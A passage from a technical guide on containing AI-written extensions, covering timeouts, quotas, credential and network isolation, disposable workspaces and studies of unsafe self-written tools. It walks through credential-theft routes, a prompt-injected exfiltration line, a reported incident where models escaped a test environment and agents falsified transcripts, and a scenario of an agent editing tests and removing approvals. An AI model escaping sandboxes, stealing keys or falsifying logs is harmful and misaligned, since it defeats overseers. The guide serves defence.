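The highest peak they measured would just fit into 4 GiB, though sampling once a second can miss a short peak. A log parser probably needs far less memory than a test suite. The company could run a few trusted parsers on its largest logs and add a margin to the recorded peaks. It should run each parser several times, because repeated runs can differ. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent wrote a different solution each time, so a finished parser should vary less.

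### When the time runs out

The controller has to enforce a limit on elapsed time with its own clock, but it can let the agent that writes the code request the length of the limit. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that carry out psychology experiments with human participants, the coding agent chooses a timeout for each piece of code, up to a maximum it cannot change. This suits programs with very different running times. A single limit is enough for similar programs, such as log parsers that all do the same job.

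When a trial run times out, any processes the child process has started must end too, but Python's standard `run` function doesn't ensure this. It kills the child and waits for it to end, according to the module's documentation (Åstrand, *subprocess*).

Suppose a log parser starts a helper to decompress a file, and both hang. After 30 seconds the controller kills the parser, but the helper keeps running and still holds the output pipe it inherited. A program reading from a pipe reaches the end of the output only when every process that could write to the pipe has closed its end. If the controller tries to collect the parser's remaining output, it therefore waits for the helper, which may never finish. On Python's bug tracker, eryksun (2021) pointed out that `communicate`, the usual function for collecting output, can block indefinitely even after the child has ended, on both Unix and Windows.

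The same thing can happen after a trial succeeds. A parser may finish in two seconds but leave a background helper behind, and the controller then keeps waiting for output. In the example, each such helper could block one of the eight places for the rest of the night, and eight of them would stop the queue. The processor limit never stops the helpers because they are only sleeping.

The cure is to end the whole group, whether the trial succeeded, failed or ran out of time:

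1. The controller uses `cgroup.kill`. The kernel then kills every member, including processes that have moved to a session of their own and processes that are starting children at that moment.
2. It waits until the kernel reports that the group has no living members.
3. It reads whatever is left in the pipe, up to the output limit, and closes it.
4. It records why the trial ended, so that a timeout doesn't look like a crash or a wrong answer.

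The second step also needs a short time limit, because a process waiting on a faulty disk can survive a forced kill for a while. If the group is still not empty after a few seconds, the controller should stop using that place and alert someone.

With this in place, the night's work should still take about half an hour even if all 500 candidates hang for the full 30 seconds. The queue would then take 500 × 30 / 8 = 1,875 seconds, plus the time for starting and cleaning up.

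### Output floods and full disks

A parser stuck in a loop that prints 200 MB a second produces 6 GB in 30 seconds, and eight such parsers produce 48 GB. When the controller collects this output in memory, the kernel counts it as the controller's memory, so the 4 GiB cap on each candidate doesn't limit it.

The controller protects against excessive output by limiting how much it reads, to 1 MiB per result in the example. This limit should apply to the combined size of normal output and error messages. Once a candidate reaches it, the controller should end the candidate's process group and record the reason. If the controller only stopped reading, the candidate would keep its slot until the timeout.

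Output sent to a file can fill the disk instead of memory. The file-size limit caps each file, but a candidate can still write many files. The control-group setting `io.max` limits the speed of reading and writing but not how much data stays on the disk. At 50 MB a second, a candidate could write 1.5 GB in 30 seconds. If nobody deleted the files, 500 such candidates would leave 750 GB on the disk after one night, somewhat less than the terabyte that The AI Scientist used.

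The trial needs a quota, which is a limit on stored data. One way to set a quota is to give each trial its own file system with a fixed size, such as 1 GiB. The eight trials then occupy at most 8 GiB at any time, provided the controller deletes each file system afterwards. Some Linux file systems can also set a quota for a single directory and everything below it. In both cases the builder should also limit the number of files, because a disk can reach its maximum number of files while it still has free space.

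A small file system can be kept in memory instead of on disk. Its contents then count towards the candidate's 4 GiB, so the parser and its files must fit within that limit together.

A quota on the trial directory limits disk use only if the candidate cannot write anywhere else. A parser running under the engineer's account could still fill the engineer's home directory, so the quota depends on file restrictions that a plain child process lacks. The controller's records should be on a separate file system so that, even when a trial's space is full, the controller can still write down what happened.

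### Counting paid calls

Some extensions call a language model themselves, for example a tool that summarises error messages. The provider charges for each call, usually by the amount of text. A candidate could spend hundreds of dollars without exceeding the kernel's limits on processor time, memory and disk, because a paid call needs only a little network traffic and some waiting.

The controller has to count paid calls, and its count is reliable only if the candidate can't make them without going through it. The candidate sends each request to the controller, which checks the budget, makes the call and returns the answer. This also keeps the provider's key out of the child process.

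The controller should deduct the highest possible price from the budget before it sends a request, then return the difference once the actual price is known. If it deducted the price only after the answer arrived, a candidate could send a hundred requests at once before any charge was recorded. To calculate the highest possible price, the controller needs a maximum length for both the question and the answer. Retries after an error should count too, since the provider may charge for them.

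*CodeScientist* (2025) describes another automated research system, which limits both each round of debugging and all the rounds together. Model calls may cost up to $1 per round, with a total cost limit of $10. Each round may run for 90 minutes and all the rounds together for 6 hours, so four full-length rounds use up the time. Without the overall limits, a program that kept failing could go through round after round without exceeding the limits on any one of them.

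A loop that tries hundreds of candidates overnight also needs a spending limit for the whole night. Suppose the company also lets its harness write tools that call a model, and allows each candidate 20 calls at no more than 2 cents each. Each candidate could then cost 40 cents, and 500 candidates could cost $200. If the company wants to spend at most $50 a night, the controller has to keep a running total and stop starting such candidates once less than 40 cents remain. It should store the total on disk so that a restart during the night doesn't reset the budget to $50.

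A record of how each run spent time and money makes these limits easier to adjust. *ScienceClaw* (2026), for instance, describes a ledger that lists the elapsed time and tokens (the units of text that providers usually charge for) for each phase of a run. The log parsers themselves should make no paid calls, so the controller can refuse every request for one.

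## Keeping credentials and the network out of reach

A log parser can copy the company's cloud key without exceeding its limits on time, memory, disk or paid calls, because reading a short string takes almost no resources. If the parser runs as a plain child process, it runs under the engineer's account. That account has access to the key because the engineer needs it, so the kernel lets the parser read it too.

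A credential can leak without any attack. Potiuk (2026) gives an example in *RFC-AI-0002*, a proposal for running coding agents more safely in Apache Software Foundation projects. A user asks an agent to set up a GitHub login, and the agent reads a file of saved passwords to spare the user a step. The passwords are then part of the text the model processes.

### Where the credentials are

The table lists the places where a candidate on the company's host could find credentials and the remedy for each. The last row applies if the host is a rented cloud machine.

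| Place | What it may give the candidate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited environment variables | The cloud key, if the engineer's login script sets it | Build the child's environment from an allowed list |
| Key files in the home directory | The saved cloud key, login keys for servers, a token for the code-hosting site | Use a separate account with an empty home directory |
| Sockets of key agents | The use of login keys held in memory | Use a separate account, and leave the socket's location out of the environment |
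| Inherited open files | Anything the controller had open, such as the score table | Close every handle except input, output and error messages |
| Other processes of the same user | Keys in the memory or starting environment of the controller and other programs | Use a separate account |
| The cloud provider's credential address | Temporary credentials for the machine's own role | Give the machine no role, or block the address |

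A separate account does not block access to inherited open files, because the kernel already checked permission when the controller opened them. Developers also often keep keys outside the home directory, in a settings file next to the source code. Anthropic warns in its guide to secure deployment that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials.

A key agent is a program that keeps private login keys in memory and uses them on behalf of other programs. It takes requests through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file. OpenSSH's *ssh-agent(1)* describes the socket as accessible only to the current user but "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". A candidate cannot copy a private key through the socket, but while it runs it can log in to any server that accepts the key. Removing the variable that holds the socket's location prevents accidental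 use, but programs under the same account can still connect to the socket.

A candidate can also get credentials from other processes through the debugging interfaces mentioned earlier. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page calls it a troubling weakness that a user's programs can examine each other's memory and extract credentials. Yama, an optional part of the kernel, restricts this with a four-level setting. At level 0, a process can attach to almost any other process of the same user, though some, such as OpenSSH's key agent, opt out. At level 1, it can normally attach only to its own descendants, so a candidate cannot attach to the controller that started it. Level 2 reserves the interface for administrators, and level 3 disables it.

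Level 1 is worth having, but it doesn't protect the environment that each program started with, which Linux presents as a file. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), the file does not reflect changes that the program later makes to its environment. A controller that receives a key in an environment variable and then deletes the variable may therefore still expose the key. Reading the file requires a weaker permission than attaching to the process. The kernel normally grants that permission within one account, and Yama does not restrict it. It is safer for the controller to read its keys from a protected file or a secrets manager, and for the candidate to run under another account.

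The cloud provider's credential address is easy to overlook because nobody puts anything there by hand. A company can assign a role (a set of rights) to a machine it rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Programs on the machine then ask a fixed address for temporary credentials for that role. AWS warns that potentially any software on the machine can view the data at this address, because no authentication protects it. AWS's *Get the full benefits of IMDSv2 and disable IMDSv1* explains that the newer version of the service requires a program to request a session token first. A candidate can still get the credentials, because it can request a token like any other program on the machine.

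If the host needs no role, the company should not assign one. Otherwise, a firewall rule can restrict access to the address by account. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* gives rules that block particular accounts and rules that block every account except those on a list. AWS suggests that the allowed list may be easier to manage, because it requires someone to decide which software needs access. If the log-parsing company blocked its eight trial accounts by name and later added a ninth, the ninth would have access until somebody added it to the rule. By default, these Linux firewall rules disappear when the machine restarts, so the controller should check for them before each night's work.

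### A clean environment and a separate account

The remedies below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and they work best together. The easiest is to build the child process's environment from a list of allowed variables, as in the careful launch described earlier. If the list omits a variable the program needs, the program will usually fail on its first run, so the omission is easy to notice.

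Potiuk's wrapper for coding agents starts from an empty environment and passes on about a dozen kinds of values, such as the search path and the language setting. A user can add one credential for a single session. The values it always passes on include the location of the SSH key agent's socket, which an engineer who signs changes to a repository may want but a log parser doesn't need. The allowed list for trial runs therefore has to be shorter than one for an interactive agent. Someone also has to check the values as well as the names, since a web address in a harmless-looking setting can contain a password. Restricting the environment does not stop the code from reading the key file.

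Running the candidate under a separate account closes several gaps at once. The kernel then refuses access to the engineer's private files, to the key agent's socket and to the memory and starting environment of the engineer's programs. The set-up takes four steps:

1. An administrator creates one account for each of the eight places, with an empty home directory and no administrator rights.
2. The administrator leaves these accounts out of the engineer's groups. Membership of the group that controls Docker, for example, amounts to administrator rights on a normal installation.
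3. A small trusted launcher, which has permission to change accounts, switches to the trial account and gives up that permission.
4. Only then does the launcher load the candidate.

Files that every account may read remain exposed. Many systems create new files with that permission, so a trial account may be able to read the company's repository, including any key saved in it, unless the engineer has restricted access. The new account also has the same network access as the old one.

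A builder can also hide the home directory with a file restriction instead of a second account. Potiuk's set-up blocks commands from reading the home directory, except for the folder with the GitHub token, which the GitHub command needs. A separate rule stops the agent's own file-reading tool from opening that folder. This is meant to let trusted commands use the token while keeping it out of the model's text. But a candidate also runs as a command, so the exception would let it read the token. A trial run therefore needs a separate configuration without such exceptions.

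### A machine without secrets

A wrong file permission cannot reveal a key that the trial machine has never held. In their paper on *GoEx*, a system for running actions that a language model chooses, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed that giving the model no credentials makes safety trivial "at the expense of losing utility". That loss would be serious for an assistant that sends email, but a log parser loses nothing because it never needed a credential.

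The difficulty is keeping secrets off the machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises against putting keys in images (the templates for creating such machines), source code or logs. Logs are a particular problem because the candidates have to read them. A web server's log can contain login tokens or password-reset links, since some websites put these in the addresses that visitors request. The company should replace such values before it copies sample logs to the trial machine.

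Connecting the two machines can also put a secret within reach of the generated code. In OpenAI's arrangement, the environment that runs the code holds a key that the code can read. OpenAI limits the damage by allowing that key only to connect environments and by keeping the application's main key elsewhere. The log-parsing company could avoid the problem by having the controller open every connection, so that the trial machine needs no key of its own.

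Some internal services require no credentials. A database may accept any request from inside the company's network, so a candidate on a machine in that network could use it even if the machine is otherwise empty.

### Brokers and short-lived credentials

Some extensions do need an outside service. Suppose the company also lets its harness write tools that fetch old logs from cloud storage. A broker, a trusted service that holds the key, can make those calls for the candidate, just as the controller makes paid calls to a model. Anthropic recommends this pattern and notes that the broker can also record every request and keeps the credentials in one place.

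The broker can be a proxy or a dedicated service. A proxy adds the key to ordinary web requests as they pass through, so existing programs work with few changes. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the proxy has to decrypt each request and encrypt it again, and the trial environment has to trust the proxy's certificate. A dedicated service avoids this because it accepts its own small set of commands and makes the encrypted connection itself. For newly written tools, the dedicated service is usually simpler.

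The broker must add the key outside the trial environment. Patil and colleagues suggest replacing the real key with a dummy in the text that the model reads, which hides the key from the model and its provider. But in their design, the sandbox that runs the generated code may still receive a specific real key, and the code can read it. OpenAI likewise says that secrets managers don't protect a secret from generated code once someone puts it in that code's environment.

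A tool can still misuse a key that the broker hides from it. If the storage key permits deletion and the broker forwards every storage request, a faulty tool can empty the archive without seeing the key. The broker should therefore offer only a few fixed operations. In the example, a single operation that fetches one of 200 listed logs by its number would be enough. The tool could then request the wrong log, but it could not delete one or request a file outside the list.

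Potiuk's set-up has a comparable mechanism for GitHub. Two separate programs offer named operations whose parameters have fixed types. The program for reading rejects every operation that would change something, and it does so before checking its configuration, so no edit to the configuration can enable writing. The programs also take the calling skill's identity from the caller, so Potiuk warns against relying on it. A broker has the same problem if it relies on a trial number in the request. The controller can instead create a separate socket for each trial, so that the broker can identify the trial by its socket.

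The broker holds keys and reads untrusted input, so a bug in it could expose more than one trial's data. Giving the broker a short-lived credential with one narrow right limits that damage. For the archive, the credential might permit reading one folder for 60 seconds, twice the length of a trial. A copy taken during the trial would stop working within a minute, whereas the engineer's ordinary key works until someone revokes it. OpenSSH's key agent likewise keeps keys indefinitely unless the user sets a lifetime.

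An expiry time helps only if the candidate cannot get a replacement credential. AWS frequently changes the credentials at the machine's credential address, but any program that can contact the address can collect the new ones. If no broker is possible and the candidate has to hold a credential, the main protection left is to give that credential a short lifetime and narrow permissions. Until it expires, a stolen copy may work from any other machine, and expiry does not undo the exposure of data the candidate has already read. OpenAI recommends changing credentials regularly and revoking them immediately if there is reason to suspect exposure.

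### The network as a separate control

Stealing a key requires reading it and then sending it somewhere. The measures so far limit what the code can read. Restricting egress, the traffic leaving the trial environment, limits the code's ability to send data out, including data that is not a credential. For example, the log parser has to read its sample logs, which may contain customers' addresses, and with an open connection it could publish them.

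The log parsers should run without network access. On Linux, the controller can start a candidate in its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections with no link to the outside. A container with networking switched off gives the same result. Both methods also block site name lookups, which could otherwise carry data out in the requested name. Any packages the parser needs must be installed before the trial starts.

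Cutting off the network leaves two routes open. The candidate can still reach a key agent on the same machine through a socket that appears as a file, if the candidate's account may open that file. A key can also leak through the trial's result. If a parser prints the key in an error message and the harness passes the message to the model, the key reaches the model's provider even though the trial was offline.

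When a candidate needs an outside service, the builder can allow a short list of destinations and block all others. A firewall can filter by IP address, but those addresses change, and one address may serve thousands of websites. Lists therefore often use site names, which must be enforced by a proxy that can identify the site the program is requesting.

Anthropic describes a design in which a container has no network and its only way out is a socket that leads to a proxy on the host. Removing the network is essential because builders often point programs at a proxy through an environment variable, which a program can ignore. The standard web request function in Node.js (a system for running JavaScript) ignores it by default and will connect directly if a route exists. The proxy should also look up site names itself, after checking them against the list of allowed sites. NVIDIA's *Practical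 Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends at least restricting lookups to trusted servers.

The sources disagree about macOS. Anthropic states that connections bypassing its sandbox software's proxy fail on both macOS and Linux. Potiuk, whose set-up builds on Claude Code's sandbox, reports that outgoing traffic is still unrestricted on macOS. The difference may come from versions or settings, so anyone who relies on this control on a Mac has to test it on that machine.

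A proxy that checks only the site's name also relies on the name the program supplies when it opens the connection, and it cannot see the encrypted request that follows. Large content delivery networks host many sites, so a program can sometimes give an allowed name and then request a different site on the same network. Anthropic and Potiuk both list this as a remaining risk. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names and refuse a mismatch.

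A candidate can send data out through even a single allowed destination. A list of allowed site names can't restrict which customer's account the candidate uses on a site. If the company allows a code-hosting site for downloads, a candidate may also be able to upload to a stranger's account there. Even a site that accepts no uploads receives the address of each request, which can contain text. Limiting traffic would slow the theft of a repository, but a 40-character key fits into one ordinary request. Narrow operations in a broker help more, because the candidate then chooses a log by its number instead of composing the request.

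In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports the general lesson that a candidate allowed to contact a service can also reach whatever that service can reach. OpenAI now aims for controls under which compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. A smaller builder can apply this by listing the connections of every service a candidate can contact and removing the connections the trial doesn't need.

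### The same harmful line in four configurations

Suppose one of the night's 500 parsers contains a line that collects every key and file it can read and sends them to an outside address. The model wrote the line because of an instruction planted in a log. The cloud key is in an environment variable and in a file in the engineer's home directory. The host is a rented cloud machine whose role can read the company's backups, and every account on the machine can read the repository.

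| Configuration | What the line can read | What it can send out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain child process under the engineer's account | Cloud key, repository, credentials for the backups, sample log | All of it |
| The same, with an environment from an allowed list | The same, with the key now coming from the file | All of it |
| Separate account with an empty home directory, clean environment and open network | Repository, credentials for the backups, sample log | All of it |
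| Separate machine with no secrets, role or repository, and no network | Sample log | Nothing directly; text in the result goes to the controller |

Cleaning the environment doesn't help here, although a builder who tested only the environment variables would conclude that the key was safe. The separate account protects the engineer's key, but the role's credentials still give access to the backups, which may expose more than the key would. Blocking the credential address and tightening the repository's permissions would close both gaps on the same host, and the line could then send out only the sample log.

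In the first three configurations, rejecting the parser afterwards does not undo the leak. If the company notices the leak, it has to revoke the exposed credentials, and it cannot take back a copied repository. In the fourth configuration, the attempt to send fails, and the only company data the line can put in its result is the sample log, which the controller already has.

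## Lasting side effects, including the extension that is kept

A log parser with no keys and no network access can still change the trial machine in ways that outlast the trial. When a process ends, the kernel frees its memory and closes its files and connections, but it does not undo what the process did, such as deleting files or sending messages.

### Four kinds of leftovers

| What remains | Example | How to detect it | Remedy |
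|---|---|---|---|
| Local files and caches | An unpacked log, or a changed settings file | Compare the files before and after the trial | Run the trial in a disposable workspace and delete it |
| Running processes and scheduled jobs | A background helper, or a command set to run at 3 a.m. | List the processes and jobs of the trial account | End the whole process family, and deny the account the use of schedulers |
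| State that changes the next trial | A cached answer, or a lock that nobody released | Repeat the trial in a clean workspace | Give every trial its own workspace and temporary directory |
| Effects on other systems | A sent message, or an altered customer record | Read the broker's log and the other system's records | Prevent them, because no clean-up on the trial machine reverses them |

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that a correctly isolated process can still destroy things in its own workspace. The controller should therefore put only copies of files there. To find changes, it can store a fingerprint of each file's contents before the trial. Modification dates are weaker evidence because a program can set them to any value.

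Scheduled jobs are easy to miss. When the candidate asks a system service to run a command later, the service starts that command itself. The job is not a descendant of the candidate or part of its control group, so ending the process family does not remove it. Startup files in a home directory have a similar effect, because a later session under the same account runs them. A log parser needs neither scheduled jobs nor startup files, so the administrator can bar the trial accounts from the scheduler. After each trial, the controller can check that the account has no jobs and give it a new, empty home directory.

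Patil and colleagues divide actions that affect other systems into those that software can undo and those that it can't. GoEx can save a local copy of an email before deleting it, for example, and restore it later. Users can also ask for all-or-nothing execution, in which a failure at any step returns everything to its starting state. Nobody can recall a sent email once some time has passed, so for such actions they limit the damage in advance, for instance by letting the model read mail but not send it. Even when software can undo an action, it may be too late, since deleting a chat message doesn't help if someone has already read it.

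Repeating a trial can also repeat its outside effects. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in a system they built at Amazon for agents that write their own tools. Acting on the outside world and recording the result are separate operations, so if a crash happens between them, the record doesn't show whether the action happened. If a candidate opens a support ticket and the controller crashes before recording it, a second run may open another.

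The log parsers avoid all this because they run without a network. If the company also let its harness write tools that open tickets, trials of those tools should use a stand-in for the ticket service. The stand-in returns realistic responses and records each request, so the controller can examine the tickets the tool would have opened.

### Disposable workspaces, step by step

A disposable workspace lets the candidate change any file it can see while the controller throws the changes away. It works as follows:

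1. The controller prepares a read-only base, which contains the interpreter, the approved packages and the sample logs, and stores a fingerprint of it. The candidate's own code goes into a small read-only folder of its own.
2. It adds an empty, temporary layer that the candidate can write to. On Linux, an overlay file system can show the base and the layer as a single set of folders. If the parser changes a file from the base, the kernel copies that file into the layer and changes the copy. If the parser deletes a file, the kernel puts a marker in the layer that hides the original.
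3. It runs the candidate and then ends the whole process family, before it examines any files.
4. It compares the workspace with its state before the trial. The layer holds every change, so the controller only has to list what is there. A log parser should have added a result file and perhaps some compiled Python code. A change to one of the approved packages is a reason to reject the parser.
5. It copies out only the files it named in advance, within their size limits.
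6. It deletes the layer, including after an error, and checks that the base still has the same fingerprint. If either step fails, it stops using that place.

Layers also save disk space. If the base took up 2 GiB, making a full copy for each of the night's 500 trials would mean writing 1,000 GiB. With layers, if each parser changed 2 MiB, the trials would write 1,000 MiB over the night, and at most eight layers would exist at a time.

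L3M uses a similar arrangement to run programs in containers. The program's files are read-only, the network is off, and each run can write only to a new output directory. Eisenach and colleagues proved that their plan for such a run never includes another writable directory. They explicitly assume, but have not proved, that the container software carries out the plan.

An overlay covers only the files visible through it. Each trial must also have a new system temporary directory and shared-memory area, or leftover data will accumulate there. A read-only base doesn't stop a program from connecting to a socket that appears in it as a file, so the base should contain no sockets.

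### How candidate 12 can help candidate 13

Suppose the company gives each trial its own working directory but lets all trials share the system's temporary directory. The sample logs are compressed. Candidate 12 unpacks a log into the temporary directory, misreads the dates and gets a low score. The controller rejects it and deletes its working directory, but the unpacked log remains.

Candidate 13 reads dates correctly, but its unpacking code is broken. To save time, it first checks whether an unpacked copy of the log already exists. The same model wrote both parsers and chose the same file name, so candidate 13 finds the copy that candidate 12 left. It produces a perfect table and gets full marks, and the controller accepts it. The next day it fails on the first new log, which has no unpacked copy.

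Rerunning candidate 13 in a clean workspace exposes the fault, because the unpacked log is no longer there. To confirm the cause, the controller can run candidates 12 and 13 in that order in one fresh workspace. If candidate 13 passes there but fails alone, it depends on something candidate 12 left behind. The controller should repeat both tests a few times, because a parser that fails at random could produce the same pattern by chance.

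Reruns take little time if the controller repeats only the candidates it is about to accept. If 20 of the 500 candidates reached that point, the extra runs would take at most 20 × 30 / 8 = 75 seconds. But these reruns catch only false passes. Candidate 12 could also leave a lock that makes a good parser time out, and the controller would lose that parser if it never reran rejected candidates. Clean workspaces for every trial prevent both errors, so the rerun mainly checks that the workspaces are clean.

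A clean workspace can still contain a leftover that was in the base from the start, and a rerun then has the same flaw as the original trial. For example, agents have found the human fix in a repository's history, so Shah and Kathrotia ran every task in a clean sandbox with only a single version of the repository.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

A candidate may leave a file in its workspace that a trusted program outside the workspace later runs. The boundary doesn't prevent this, even if it works perfectly during the trial, because the trusted program opens the file afterwards with its own rights. Code editors, build tools and agent harnesses often read settings from the folder they open, and some of those settings name commands to run. An engineer who opens a failed parser's workspace to see what went wrong could start such a command under their own account.

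Shah and Kathrotia warn that plain-text instructions planted in workspace notes, saved rules or tool settings can also influence an agent's later tasks.

The trial should not be able to write to any configuration that a trusted program reads, and the company should treat all of the trial's output as untrusted. Engineers who need to inspect a workspace should do so on the trial machine, with a program that ignores the folder's settings. Strangers write part of every web server's log, and some spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so the company should import the parsers' tables as plain text.

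L3M lets an agent edit a Makefile, a file that lists the commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it. The approval applies to a fingerprint of the contents of the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls. If any of these change, L3M will not run the Makefile until a person approves it again. Eisenach and colleagues also caution that building a program can itself run code, so the build needs a sandbox even if nobody runs the finished program.

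### What a clean trial leaves unknown

The accepted extension is the most lasting effect of a trial, because the controller copies it out of the workspace and installs it, after which it may run thousands of times. If the harness loads the extension into its own process, the extension also gets the harness's credentials and network access, which it did not have during the trial.

Suppose a parser sends every log line it can't read to an outside error-reporting service and continues if the send fails. The model may have copied this pattern from published code. The trial has no network, so the send fails, but the parser still produces a correct table. When the parser later runs in a harness with an open connection, it sends out the unreadable lines, some of which contain customers' addresses. More trials without a network would not reveal where those lines go, because the send would fail every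 time.

The simplest remedy is to keep the trial's restrictions after a log parser is accepted. The company can keep running each parser in a separate process, under an account with no secrets or network access. The controller should also treat refused actions as part of the trial's result. A parser that tries to open a connection should fail the trial, even if its table is correct.

Extensions that need more rights than a bare trial allows should have a second trial with stand-in services, dummy keys and otherwise the same rights they will have in use. This trial is closer to real use, but it tests only the situations the stand-ins reproduce. Malicious code can stay inactive during tests and start only when it receives a certain input.

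### Measured risks of self-written tools

Experiments can partly measure how often a useful tool later turns out to be unsafe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that create, store and reuse tools. They wrote 25 test cases, each about a different type of security weakness, and ran them with eight language models.

Every case had two similar tasks. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a given folder, and the agent could save its solution as a tool. The second was riskier. For example, the archive might now contain a file whose path pointed outside the folder. A language model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

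The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the cases on average, or 131 of 200. The rate ranged from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but no figure in its results is higher than GPT-4o's.) In 69 of the unsafe cases, the tool had a weakness. In the other 62, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. So even a perfect scan of each tool before acceptance would have missed nearly half of the unsafe cases.

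Shao and colleagues built the cases around known weaknesses, so these figures are not an estimate of how many self-written tools are unsafe in ordinary use. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models and received the best result. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

A tool can become unsafe when its task changes. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to search customer data for a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical data, the tool left ages and postal codes in place, which can be enough to identify a patient. A trial on customer data would not have revealed this problem.

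The agents also failed to notice malicious code in tools written by others. Shao and colleagues added harmful code to 371 copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The best model refused 27 of them, and two models refused only one. When instructed to check each project's safety first, the two models with reported figures refused about 69%.

They suggest scanning self-written tools automatically before saving them, and having a language model check a tool again whenever an agent uses it in a new setting. They did not test these checks. The second check targets the cases where a sound tool was used carelessly, but it relies on a model's judgement, so the restrictions on the process are still necessary.

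### Changes that are safe only separately

Extensions that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose the company accepts a parser that saves unreadable lines in a shared folder so that engineers can study them, and later accepts a tool that uploads the contents of that folder to a support service. Each passed its own trial, but together they send customers' data out of the company.

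Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in an agent that changed its memory, its instructions and skills, and its tools. They produced the changes with existing methods, and used one language model (Qwen3-32B) and three sets of safety tests. No attacker was involved.

For each test request, they chose two changes to different parts of the harness and compared four versions: the original, one with each change alone, and one with both. They counted a pair only if the first three versions behaved safely and the changes did not make the agent less useful. If the version with both changes then broke a safety rule, they checked the agent's actions for evidence that the combination had caused the violation. For groups of three changes, they required every smaller combination to be safe as well.

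| Test set | Pairs that qualified | Unsafe together | Groups of three that qualified | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 43 unsafe pairs and 18 unsafe groups of three show that separate approval does not guarantee a safe combination. They don't provide a general failure rate, because the percentages differ about tenfold between the test sets, the highest is based on only 11 pairs, and another model might behave differently.

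The time needed to test every combination grows quickly. With ten memory entries, ten instructions and ten tools, there are 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 pairs from different parts of the harness and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 groups of three. One new tool adds 120 combinations. If each test took 30 seconds and eight ran at a time, testing would take 7.5 minutes for one new tool and two and a half hours for 20.

Retesting the whole harness after each change takes fewer resources, but it detects an interaction between two changes only if a test happens to involve both. In the experiment, this method missed 6 of the 22 unsafe pairs in AgentDojo. Checking every action just before it took effect missed only one pair, but added about 104 seconds to each task.

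Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that keeps a map of combinations of changes that might affect one another. It checks an action only when every change in a combination is involved. On AgentDojo it missed two unsafe pairs and added about 33 seconds per task. A language model helps build the map, so the monitor can miss a combination that the model rates as implausible.

The log-parsing company may find it easier to remove the shared parts that let extensions affect each other. If each parser has its own folder that no other tool can read, the upload tool in the example has nothing to send.

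### A rule against widening rights

One way to reduce the risks of accepting an edit is never to give it wider rights than its parent had. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this rule for file access, network access and starting other programs. A new version of a log parser may then read the same folder as the old one, or less of it, but it can't gain network access just because the model thought of a new feature.

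The controller can enforce the rule with a list of rights for each extension, stored where no candidate can write. Before installing a new version, it checks that every folder, network destination and operation on the new list is also on the parent's. If the new list contains an extra right, the controller should refuse the version instead of quietly removing that right, which would install a combination of code and rights that nobody had tested. A person can still grant the right, but should decide that separately from accepting the code.

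The rule also has to apply when the system returns to an earlier version, since many loops keep old versions as starting points for new ones. If the company has since closed access to a folder, restoring an old parser must not restore its access to that folder. The parser's test results may also be out of date, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend retesting stored versions whenever safety rules change.

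The rule compares each new version with its parent rather than with what the task needs, so if the original parser had access to the cloud key, every later version may have it as well. Merging extensions can also create new risks. If one tool reads private logs and another uses the network, a merged tool with both sets of rights could publish the logs, which neither parent could do alone. The controller therefore has to compare the merged tool with each parent separately. Two extensions that stay within their own rights can still cause harm together, as happened with the shared folder.

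A system can also weaken its own supervision without touching the list of rights. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally removes the approval requirement for that tool. The rule would stop the new write permission but not the edited test. It would stop the last change only if the list also included required approvals.

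One proposal is to record the harness's configuration at the start of each run, at every important change and at the end, along with who asked for each change and who authorised it. The agent must not be able to write to this record, and someone has to compare it with the configuration in force, because protected storage cannot show that an entry is missing. The example given is the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. An independent investigation found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. The falsifications were small, but they show that a log is weak evidence if the agent can influence what goes into it.

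### L3M's checked programs

L3M checks what a new tool could do before the tool first runs. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. Agents write their tools in Lean too.

A person first decides what an agent may do. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each of these rights, such as reading certain folders or contacting certain websites. Any operation that affects files, the network or other programs requires the matching token, and the agent's code has no way to make one. L3M then checks each program that the agent has written:

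1. The program must have a simple, restricted form without unsafe language features. L3M checks the form before Lean processes the program in full, because that processing can itself run code.
2. The program must declare which kinds of effects it has, and it can use only those. If it fetches a web page without declaring network use, Lean rejects it.
3. L3M compares the declaration with the agent's tokens. It offers the program as a tool only if the tokens cover everything declared.

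The checks apply to the whole program, including parts that no trial would run. The parser that reports unreadable lines would have to declare network use even if every sample log were readable. An agent without network access could not add it as a tool, and a person could see why from the declaration without reading the code.

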